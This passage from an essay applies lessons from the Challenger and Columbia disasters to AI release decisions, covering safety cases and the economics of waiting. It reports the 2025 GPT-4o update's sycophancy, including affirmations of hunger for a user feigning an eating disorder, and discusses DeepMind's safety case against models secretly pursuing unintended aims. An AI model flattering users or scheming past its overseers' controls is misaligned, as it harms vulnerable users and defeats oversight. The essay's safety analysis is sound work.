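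NASA had prepared for the launch through a series of reviews, which began with written guarantees from contractors and ended with a conference of senior officials about two weeks before the flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had followed this procedure, but it found no mention of an O-ring problem in several inches of paperwork from the reviews.

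Since December 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after one seal failed in flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials at the top of the review chain did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

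On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that a hard freeze was coming to the launch site in Florida. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the site, asked the engineers to prepare a recommendation. He told them this should be an engineering decision, not one for program managers.

The main telephone conference, between people at Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site, began at 8:45 that evening. Thiokol's engineers worried that the O-rings in the booster joints would seal too slowly in the cold. When a booster ignites, the pressure bends its joints, and the first O-ring has to move quickly to close the gap. Thiokol's bench tests suggested that the second ring was a dependable backup for only about the first 170 milliseconds. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to move, which Roger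 Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. If the first ring took too long, both rings might fail to seal.

Their best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas had blown past the first ring and left jet-black grease along a wide arc of a joint in each booster. But the engineers also had to explain a launch in October 1985, when gas had got past a ring at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly, who had inspected the parts, said the damage from the cold flight was much worse. When people on the call asked him to put a number on his concern, he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back.

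Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the case for flying. By his own account, he also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

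Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. The managers had some technical arguments, including tests in which O-rings sealed even after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then agreed to recommend the launch.

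When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. McDonald, in Florida, kept objecting after the call ended. NASA's managers there told him that it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his views as advice.

### How the burden of proof changed sides

Boisjoly told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but that evening they had to prove that it wasn't. Lund, who changed his recommendation, remembered it the same way, testifying that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He had spent years defending Thiokol's readiness to skeptical people at Marshall, and it took him several days to realize that the roles had switched.

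The switch mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. According to McDonald's testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the data didn't fully establish that cold would harm the seal, but some of them suggested it would, and the forecast temperature was far outside Thiokol's experience. Such data are a reason to wait if engineers have to show that a launch is safe, but they aren't enough to stop it if engineers have to show that it is unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held on the day.

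The Rogers Commission explained the decision mainly by poor communication and pressure from a customer. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to take the dispute to the managers of the whole shuttle program, although his deputy had advised him to alert them. Late that night, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned the head of the program, Arnold Aldrich, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other top officials told the commission they had known nothing of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the people making the decision had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

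The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) recounts her argument that nobody could understand the launch by studying one evening. Engineers were surprised when they first found O-ring damage after a flight. But the shuttle had come home safely, and when the damage recurred, they found reasons to think the joint had enough margin. Over several years they came to expect damage and then accept it, even as it grew worse. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She also rejected the popular view that the teleconference was a case of groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses doubt to preserve its unity. The teleconference had 34 participants, some of whom didn't know one another.

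On Vaughan's account, the managers who demanded numbers from Boisjoly were applying NASA's usual standards for an engineering argument, not cynically gambling with the crew's lives.

If the commission was right, the engineers mostly needed a way to reach top officials. Vaughan's explanation suggests that this might have helped less than the commission supposed, because for a year the reports Aldrich received had described each new case of O-ring erosion as no cause for concern. The officials who said they would have stopped the launch were also speaking after seven people had died, and they might have been less sure at midnight on January 27.

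Vaughan's account also makes it harder to treat the engineers as reliable judges of the joint. The chart Boisjoly presented that evening included the rationale for continuing to fly with seals he knew were imperfect, and he called part of it his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. Thiokol's engineers had helped to make the damage acceptable, and they objected when the forecast went well beyond the conditions they were used to.

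If Thiokol's engineers had made the decision, Challenger would not have flown that morning. But anyone following a rule of deferring to experts would first have had to decide which experts to defer to. Hardy was Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, and the advisers he consulted during the break agreed with his reading of the data. Thiokol's engineers knew the joint better, but Marshall's managers could honestly have believed they were weighing one expert opinion against another.

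The usual burden of proof, which required engineers to show that a launch was safe, would probably have been enough to stop the Challenger launch. Lund had already recommended against launching and changed his mind only when he couldn't prove that the boosters would fail. Thiokol also had a veto, because Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over its objection, but the four managers who controlled the veto had a customer to please and gave it up. If Boisjoly or McDonald could have personally held the launch until someone above Marshall had heard the argument, the delay might have been short, since Thiokol had suggested in the first call that afternoon waiting only until noon or later the next day.

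Boisjoly told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's view and then make its own decision.

### Columbia: sixteen days without a photograph

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour, punching a hole in the leading edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside, and the shuttle broke up with seven people aboard.

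The Columbia case falls between an emergency and a planned decision. The damage had already happened and the shuttle couldn't stay in orbit indefinitely, so NASA could not postpone the problem as it could have postponed Challenger's launch. Each day that passed left less time in which a repair or rescue might have been possible. But NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on the second day of a 16-day flight, so there was time to investigate before choosing a response, much as there would be if a test midway through a training run revealed a dangerous ability.

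The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that none of the tracking cameras had a clear view of the debris hitting the wing. One had lost sight of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The photo analysts had never seen such a large piece of debris hit so late in an ascent, so they asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to find out whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit.

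Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. They relied on a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will dig into the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Earlier tests had checked the formula on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but this piece measured about 1,200. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile.

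The team discounted this alarming result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. But the team knew it was guessing, and on January 21 every member supported asking for pictures. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, emailed the request to an engineering manager. That day a manager at United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, had also asked NASA about getting pictures after hearing from employees on the team.

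The next morning, Hale and another manager, Lambert Austin, got the military to start preparing. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that oversaw the flight, heard about it and asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They all said no. NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. The board, known as the CAIB, notes that Ham never asked the engineers who were studying the strike.

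Notes from the time record Ham's reasoning that even if the pictures showed damage, nobody could do anything about it. Taking them would also have interrupted the crew's experiments. Some managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see, and nobody tried to find out. The board thought the schedule mattered too. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station in February 2004, and Ham was asking whether the foam would delay the next flight.

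A contractor's manager then told the team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what that meant, most shrugged. They wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but could get them only by first showing that it was bad. Challenger's engineers had faced a similar demand for proof, but Columbia's managers also refused to collect the evidence that might have met it.

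Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it, he cited the NASA posters that urged people to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass his superiors. A day later, someone in mission operations offered to pursue the request through a different channel, but Rocha declined because he expected the managers to refuse again.

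### The experts' own verdict

Ham and her colleagues did listen to an expert. They regarded Calvin Schomburg, an engineer with close ties to the shuttle's managers, as an authority on its heat protection. He told them that the foam would cause a maintenance problem at worst and that pictures were unnecessary. Schomburg knew about tiles but was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's leading edge, where the fatal hole was, and nobody established the limits of his knowledge. This is a clear case of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise.

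The Debris Assessment Team presented its findings on January 24, to a room so crowded that people lined the hallway. It stressed how uncertain its analysis was but concluded that the analysis had not revealed a danger to the flight. An hour later, a manager relayed this to Ham's team without the charts, and nobody asked him a technical question about the analysis. The official minutes of that meeting don't mention the strike. On January 27, a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed that the flight was safe. They all agreed, though most of the engineers involved still wanted pictures.

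These engineers would probably have given the same answer as the managers on whether Columbia was safe to return, but if NASA had let them decide whether to photograph the shuttle, it would have had the pictures. It is less certain that the pictures would have saved the crew. While the board was still investigating, the journalist Tim Furniss wrote that it was unknown whether they would have changed the outcome. A study for the board later judged a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis challenging but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

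The team needed the authority to demand evidence. This is a smaller power than the right to stop a launch, because it only requires the organization to investigate. An AI company could give its testers a similar power, such as a right to the computing time, model access or usage records they need to resolve a doubt. If the company refused a request, it would then have to explain why it did not want the evidence.

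A protected channel for doubts might not have been enough on its own, because it helps only if the person who hears the doubts is willing to overrule the people in charge of the schedule. On the day of the cancellation, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, heard about the possibility of getting pictures and said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

### The board's yardstick

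The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged NASA as an organization using research on high-reliability organizations and Perrow's more pessimistic theory of normal accidents. It said neither was "entirely appropriate" for understanding the accident, but used well-known traits from both as a "yardstick".

One of these traits was the ability to centralize or decentralize authority as needed, which the board called the hallmark of a high-reliability organization. The board praised mission control's decentralized approach to solving unexpected problems. But it found that when a group such as the Debris Assessment Team pushed back against direction from the center, managers could stifle its analysis. The team had the right expertise, but its charter was "fuzzy" and it had little direct connection to Ham's team. The board considered this lack of connection the most compelling reason communication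 was so poor during the flight. It wanted the engineers' analysis to reach the decision-makers, a more modest aim than letting the engineers decide.

NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer" of a problem, much as a sailor can on a flight deck. The board found this untrue in practice. NASA had created a new safety office after Challenger, but the programs it was supposed to check still funded much of its safety work. In 2002, an outside task force had proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that it could block any flight. The board considered the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations or intervene during a flight.

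Boin and Schulman (2008) objected in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* that the board had misread and misapplied the research. Schulman was himself a researcher in the field and had worked with the Berkeley team. They argued that in human spaceflight NASA "has never been, nor could it be, a high-reliability organization".

This is plausible because the organizations in the original studies tried to avoid learning by trial and error, whereas NASA flew an experimental vehicle a few times a year and learned about O-rings and foam largely by examining what came back from flights. Dulac, Marais and Leveson reached a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective.

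Boin and Schulman want to assess NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead, using a framework designed for that purpose. An organization that can't meet the standard of an aircraft carrier gains little from hearing that it has failed. It is more useful to ask how hard the organization looks for risks it doesn't yet understand, and whether the people who accept those risks know about them. NASA did badly on both counts in 2003, when managers turned down a request for a photograph and then received a summary without the engineers' charts.

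The board was more cautious than this criticism suggests, since it had said that the theory didn't entirely fit. An unreachable benchmark can still reveal weaknesses, and the board's findings about the Debris Assessment Team don't depend on whether NASA could ever have become a high-reliability organization. But the objection applies with some force to AI companies, which resemble the shuttle program more than an aircraft carrier. A developer that models itself on a carrier may become as confident as the carrier's operators, who have much better reasons for their confidence.

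### The ChatGPT update that felt "slightly off"

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they seemed to want to hear. It could flatter them, encourage their anger or urge them to act on impulse. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT provided them. About 500 million people were using the service each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

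A few days later OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had criticized the first statement as thin, likened this one to a good postmortem of a service outage. The account is still OpenAI's own description of its mistake, but much of it is unflattering to the company.

OpenAI had combined several changes to the model that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

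Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The company also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some said its behavior felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

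OpenAI says it then had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and now calls that the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, since people often like a model that agrees with them. The fault that bothered the testers may even have raised the update's score.

OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster than NASA could have. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so everyone had the old model back roughly five days after the rollout began. A defender of the original decision could argue that launching and watching closely is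 reasonable when a company can reverse a launch so fast. But some users may have acted on the model's encouragement during those five days, and restoring the old version did not help them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when quantitative results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

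Letting the testers decide might not have prevented the launch. OpenAI doesn't report that any of them asked for a delay, and a person who finds a model slightly off may still think it good enough to release. A protected channel for raising concerns wouldn't have made much difference either, because the decision-makers had already heard the doubts. Changing the burden of proof, so that someone had to explain the testers' unease before launch, is more promising. A few days of asking what felt wrong and testing for it might well have uncovered the flattery.

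In all three cases, the people with doubts lost the argument partly because they lacked data, and their organizations had some responsibility for that. Boisjoly had spent months trying to get measurements of cold O-rings. NASA cancelled the photographs Rocha's team had requested. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy but built no launch test for it. A manager who asks a worried expert for numbers should therefore also ask why the numbers don't exist, because a lack of evidence is a poor guide to the risk when nobody has looked for any.

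### Doubts that turned out to be wrong

These cases are persuasive partly because people know how they ended. Investigators start from a failure and look back for warnings, and in a large organization they will usually find some. Commissions don't study launches that engineers opposed but that went well. Roberts conceded that research on high reliability has the opposite problem, because it starts with organizations that succeeded.

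Some of the doubts that shuttle managers set aside were about dangers that didn't cause the accidents. On the morning of Challenger's last flight, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch. McDonald had raised the ice too, along with the rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. If the O-rings had sealed, the managers who launched despite the ice would have looked sensible. During Columbia's flight, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center worried that the shuttle might have to land on two flat tires. They were right to be concerned about the foam strike but didn't consider that the shuttle might break up before it reached the runway.

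Studying only disasters can make experts' warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a company makes 200 launches, of which 4 end badly. Its testers object to 3 of those 4, and also to 49 of the 196 launches that turn out fine, so they are right in 3 of their 52 objections, or about 6 percent. Someone who studies only the failures will find that managers ignored a warning in three cases out of four and may conclude that the testers are nearly always right.

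Such testers could still be very valuable. If each objection held a launch for two days while someone investigated, the company would lose 104 days across 200 launches and have a chance to catch three of the four failures. But if each objection cancelled the launch for good, the company would give up 49 sound products to avoid three bad ones. That might be worthwhile if the failures were catastrophic, but not for most software. The testers' record can therefore justify letting them delay a launch even when it doesn't justify giving them the final decision.

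Nobody knows the real figures at AI companies. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of launching it there, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had thought an earlier update seemed slightly off when nothing was wrong. A company could find out by having testers write down their doubts before each launch and checking a few months later which were justified.

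## Burden of proof, reversibility and the value of waiting

A company can decide on a release without working out who knows most about the model. It can instead set a burden of proof, a rule for who has to show what before the release goes ahead. NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof the night before Challenger's last flight.

Which side has the burden of proof hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming. But the evidence about a new model is usually inconclusive, so whichever side has to prove its point will often lose.

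### Claim, argument, evidence and challenge

In several hazardous industries, people who want to go ahead with a system have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Under the older approach, firms had to follow detailed design rules. After a series of accidents, critics objected that a firm could comply without thinking through how its own plant might fail.

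In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how a safety case could work for advanced models. They assume a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer first states a claim precise enough to be proved false, which in their sketch is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer then divides this into smaller claims, each stating that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, and explains why together they establish the main claim. Test results and reports from outside red teams serve as evidence for the smaller claims.

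The developer also has to say where the argument stops applying. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and build tools around it. After that, the developer must write a new case.

Other people then look for reasons why the argument might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. The developer has to answer each one or admit that it can't. The unease that OpenAI's testers felt about the 2025 ChatGPT update would have counted as a defeater.

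Experts do most of this work on both sides. They run the tests, write the argument and look for flaws in it. Their reputation should matter less than it does on a flight deck, because reviewers have time to check the evidence.

In the scheme that Buhl and colleagues propose, a review team inside or outside the company judges the safety case, but the decision to accept the remaining risk belongs to senior managers, the board or a regulator, not to the experts. Safety engineers call whoever accepts that risk the risk owner. Naming the risk owner is useful because nobody can later blame the decision on the tests.

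The developer bears the burden of proof partly because it has the information. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but have different incentives from the public, so outsiders should closely watch how developers apply those practices.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Most practitioners still consider them effective, but critics say they can create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and almost as hard to review. The evidence for safety cases is therefore about as weak as the evidence for deference to expertise, but industries at least developed them for decisions that take months.

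### Safety cases at AI companies

Under the safety policy Google DeepMind (2025) published in February, staff prepare a safety case once a model reaches a level of ability that the company considers dangerous, and general release follows only if a corporate governance body approves it. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. This partly fills a gap, since internal use is easy to overlook.

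A later version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds a section on governance. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and understand its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months as outside reviewers trying to show that the system was not safe.

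The premise about stealth is at least weaker than it looked. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software change sent millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes. In both cases a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it, and a model with the right access might get a harmful change through in the same way. The CrowdStrike losses meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, though Knight Capital's do not.

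The tests also supported less than Google DeepMind needed. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly at the tasks the company had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. The company had listed several defeaters (reasons its argument might fail) without estimating how serious they were or explaining why it could accept them. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the release or had written it purely as research.

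The reviewers also praised the company for explaining its reasoning unusually clearly, which allowed six people working one day a week to find so much to dispute. But the review took three months, and OpenAI has been releasing a new version about every seven weeks, so reviewers would have to start well before the model is finished.

Feakins and colleagues think work on AI safety cases starts too late. They say AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case but use it mainly to justify a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and firing birds at it is one check among many. An AI developer that only tests the finished model is arguing that the model is safe because nobody found anything wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people write the document to justify a decision they have already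 made.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that do a similar job. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic (2026) partly addressed this complaint in an April 2026 revision, which gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out how such reviews work. A reviewer whom the company cannot choose alone is more likely to press objections to the company's argument, but the company's leaders still judge whether they have answered those objections.

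### Why a good bet can be worth postponing

A burden of proof determines who must make the case, but not how long to keep looking for evidence. Economists have studied this question of timing. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that a project can be worth doing on average and still be worth postponing. Henry's examples included a ring road around Paris that would destroy public woodland.

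The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. If the owner waits to learn how valuable the forest is, clearing it will then be worth 140, while keeping it will be worth 320 if it contains something precious, such as useful genetic information, or 60 if it contains little. The owner can choose the better option after waiting, but clearing the forest today gives up any chance of the 320. The quasi-option value is what the owner gains by being able to learn before making an irreversible choice.

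Henry showed that even people who don't mind risk will make irreversible choices too often if they treat uncertain benefits as certain to equal their average. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, expressed this as a rule that firms should invest only when deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits rise in proportion to the project's scale. Economists later disputed how far the result extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that it holds widely and that the exceptions are rather special. Publishing a model's weights is close to all-or-nothing, so the dispute matters little for that decision.

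Suppose a model is safe with probability 0.9. Releasing it now gains 100 if it is safe and loses 800 if it is not. Waiting reduces the gain to 80, because users get the model later, but does not change the possible loss.

| Choice | Result if safe (0.9) | Average result if dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −800 | 10 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | +80 | −800 | −8 |
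| Wait for a test that catches 60% of dangerous models | +80 | −320 | 40 |
| Wait for a perfect test | +80 | 0 | 72 |
| Release now, with a quick withdrawal if it proves dangerous | +100 | −50 | 85 |

A company that compared releasing now only with never releasing would release, because an expected value of 10 is better than zero. But it could expect 72 by waiting for a perfect test. The exact rule, given by Traeger (2013) in *What's the Option?*, is that acting now is best only if its expected value exceeds the value of being able to act later plus the value of what one would learn in the meantime. Here, being able to act later is worth nothing by itself, because releasing later without the test would lose 8 on average and the company would do better to hold the model back, so all 72 comes from the test.

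Delaying a decision is a waste if nothing is learned in the meantime. An executive who wants to postpone a release "to be careful" should be able to say what evidence will arrive during the delay and how it could change the decision.

The test doesn't have to be very good. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if it is, c the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and D the part of the gain that delay destroys. If the test raises no false alarms, waiting beats releasing now when

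p × c × L > (1 − p) × D

The left side is the loss the company can expect to avoid by waiting, and the right side is the benefit it can expect to give up. With the numbers above, the condition is 80c > 18, so waiting is better if the test catches more than 22.5 percent of dangerous models. With the test that catches 60 percent of them, waiting would remain better even if it wrongly rejected up to about 41 percent of safe models.

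People who disagree about the danger can still agree to wait, and they often find it easier to agree on what to find out next than on whether to release. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent expects to gain 55 by releasing now, while someone who puts it at 15 percent expects to lose 35. Both would do better to wait for the 60 percent test, which raises their expected values to 60 and 20 respectively.

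These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 800. The OECD mentions a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than valuing the forests correctly. A company could make the mistake of refining its estimate of what a test would catch while guessing at how much harm a disaster would do.

### What a company can undo

The answer changes in the last row of the table, where a quick withdrawal would limit the loss to 50. Releasing now is then worth 85, more than waiting for even a perfect test. Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on how far the company can reverse a release.

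Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, based on how far the effects would fade if people stopped causing them, or could be reversed if people tried. By this standard, the company can undo some parts, but not all, of each of the four main kinds of decision about a model.

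| Decision | What the company can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Its own download page and its support for the model | Copies that other people hold, the changes they make to them and whatever they do with them |
| Release through a service | Access, safeguards and the choice of version, within hours or days | Harm to users, attacks that have succeeded and answers that people have saved |
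| Limited early access | Each partner's access | What partners have learned, passed on or let others steal |
| Starting a training run | The run itself, by pausing it, going back to a saved copy or deleting the model | Money and computing time, stolen weights and any damage the model did with its tools |

Waiting is worth most for published weights, because the loss stays close to 800 however quickly the company notices the danger. A company can still give some people access while it waits, by offering the model through a service first and publishing the weights some months later, but it can't do this in the opposite order. People who need to run the model on their own machines lose something during those months, and D should include that loss.

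For a service, the choice between releasing now and waiting depends on how soon somebody notices the harm. Suppose the loss of 800 builds up evenly over sixteen weeks. A company that withdraws the model after one week loses 50, as in the table. If it takes eight weeks, it loses 400, and releasing now is worth only 50, while waiting for the 60 percent test is worth 56. The two choices are worth the same at six weeks. OpenAI noticed the problem with its flattering update within days, but the British report on Mythos 5's behavior in a hacking exercise came out eight weeks after that model's release. Switching a model off also doesn't help against harm that comes all at once, such as a single successful attack on a power grid.

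Limited early access is a middle option between releasing and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for firms considering whether to adopt AI. A firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own needs. For a limited cost, it can run a pilot to learn about them before it commits.

The same logic can apply to a developer. Suppose a company runs the 60 percent test and then gives the model to a small group before general release. The extra delay cuts the gain from a safe model to 75. The group exposes half of the dangers the test missed, at a loss of 40 each time. The expected value rises from 40 to about 51. This works only while the group stays small and the company watches it closely, and Anthropic's Mythos trial became more like a release with each partner it added.

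Waiting before a training run usually has little benefit, because the best way to learn what a model can do is to train it and test saved copies along the way. The company can stop if a test result is alarming. But some choices are hard to correct later. Feakins and colleagues note that a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons comes from the data used in its first training stage, and that later safeguards only partly reduce the danger. A safety argument before the run should therefore cover the data, the protection of the weights and the systems that the model can reach during training. It can leave release for later.

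Once a company has spent a lot of money on a model, leaving it unused looks like a waste. The money is gone either way and shouldn't affect the decision, but it probably will.

### Lives and markets lost to delay

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would speed up the search for a drug, delaying the model means some patients will die because the drug arrives later. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where both spending money too early and letting the planet warm are hard to undo.

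The case for waiting should count these losses. In the example, the 60 percent test is worth waiting for unless delay eliminates more than 53 of the 100 points of benefit. The benefit of a release is only its improvement over the models people already have. A company can also reduce the losses by giving medical researchers early access while everyone else waits.

But this objection is right about many releases. If the chance of danger is 1 percent instead of 10, releasing now is worth 91 and waiting for the same test is worth 76. Releasing now is better whenever the chance is below 4 percent. Most small updates to a model that people have used safely for months are probably well below that, and a company that demanded a long delay for each one would lose benefits unnecessarily.

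Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, present an economic model in which a technology that promises faster growth should usually spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay takes little from a long and prosperous future. This gives some support to people who favor delay, but it is less persuasive for a patient who can't wait for the benefits. In the model, private firms also tend to adopt such a technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

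One objection to waiting is that a rival may release a similar model and cause the same disaster while a careful company waits. With the 60 percent test, waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of such a release is above 62.5 percent. Lost market share is a loss to the company, but much of it is a gain to the rival, so it shouldn't count in full when the question is what is best for everyone.

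A company that waits alone may lose some influence over how others behave. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defends the changes and accepts that the company was responsible for an earlier impression that it would pause on its own under some conditions. That risk of losing influence is a good argument for common standards, but a weaker one for releasing a particular model that a company's own tests have not cleared.

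### Evidence that comes only from use

Some problems appear only when many people use a model. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this can change how fast a technology should be adopted. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend slow adoption, and assume that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, however many people use it. If society instead learns by using the technology, as Gans assumes, faster adoption is often better.

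Suppose that a technology in Gans's model would do five times as much damage as good if it turned out to be harmful, and that the next period counts nine tenths as much as this one. Without learning, the technology is worth adopting if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. If people learn from use and can abandon the technology later, they should adopt it fully at any chance below about 32 percent, because they may discover that it is harmless and keep the benefits. If they can't abandon it, they should adopt it fully only below about 12 percent.

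AI developers learn about harms both before and after release. A laboratory can test beforehand whether a model gives dangerous instructions about viruses, but OpenAI's small trial of its 2025 update did not reveal that the model flattered users. For harms that such trials miss, Gans has the better case, and a limited or easily reversed release is a sensible experiment.

The case for learning about harms through adoption fails for catastrophes. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the simplest version of the model assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the next period. The risk of a rare disaster could stay hidden for years, and a company can't wait for the disaster to happen to learn about it.

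### Proof that is never complete

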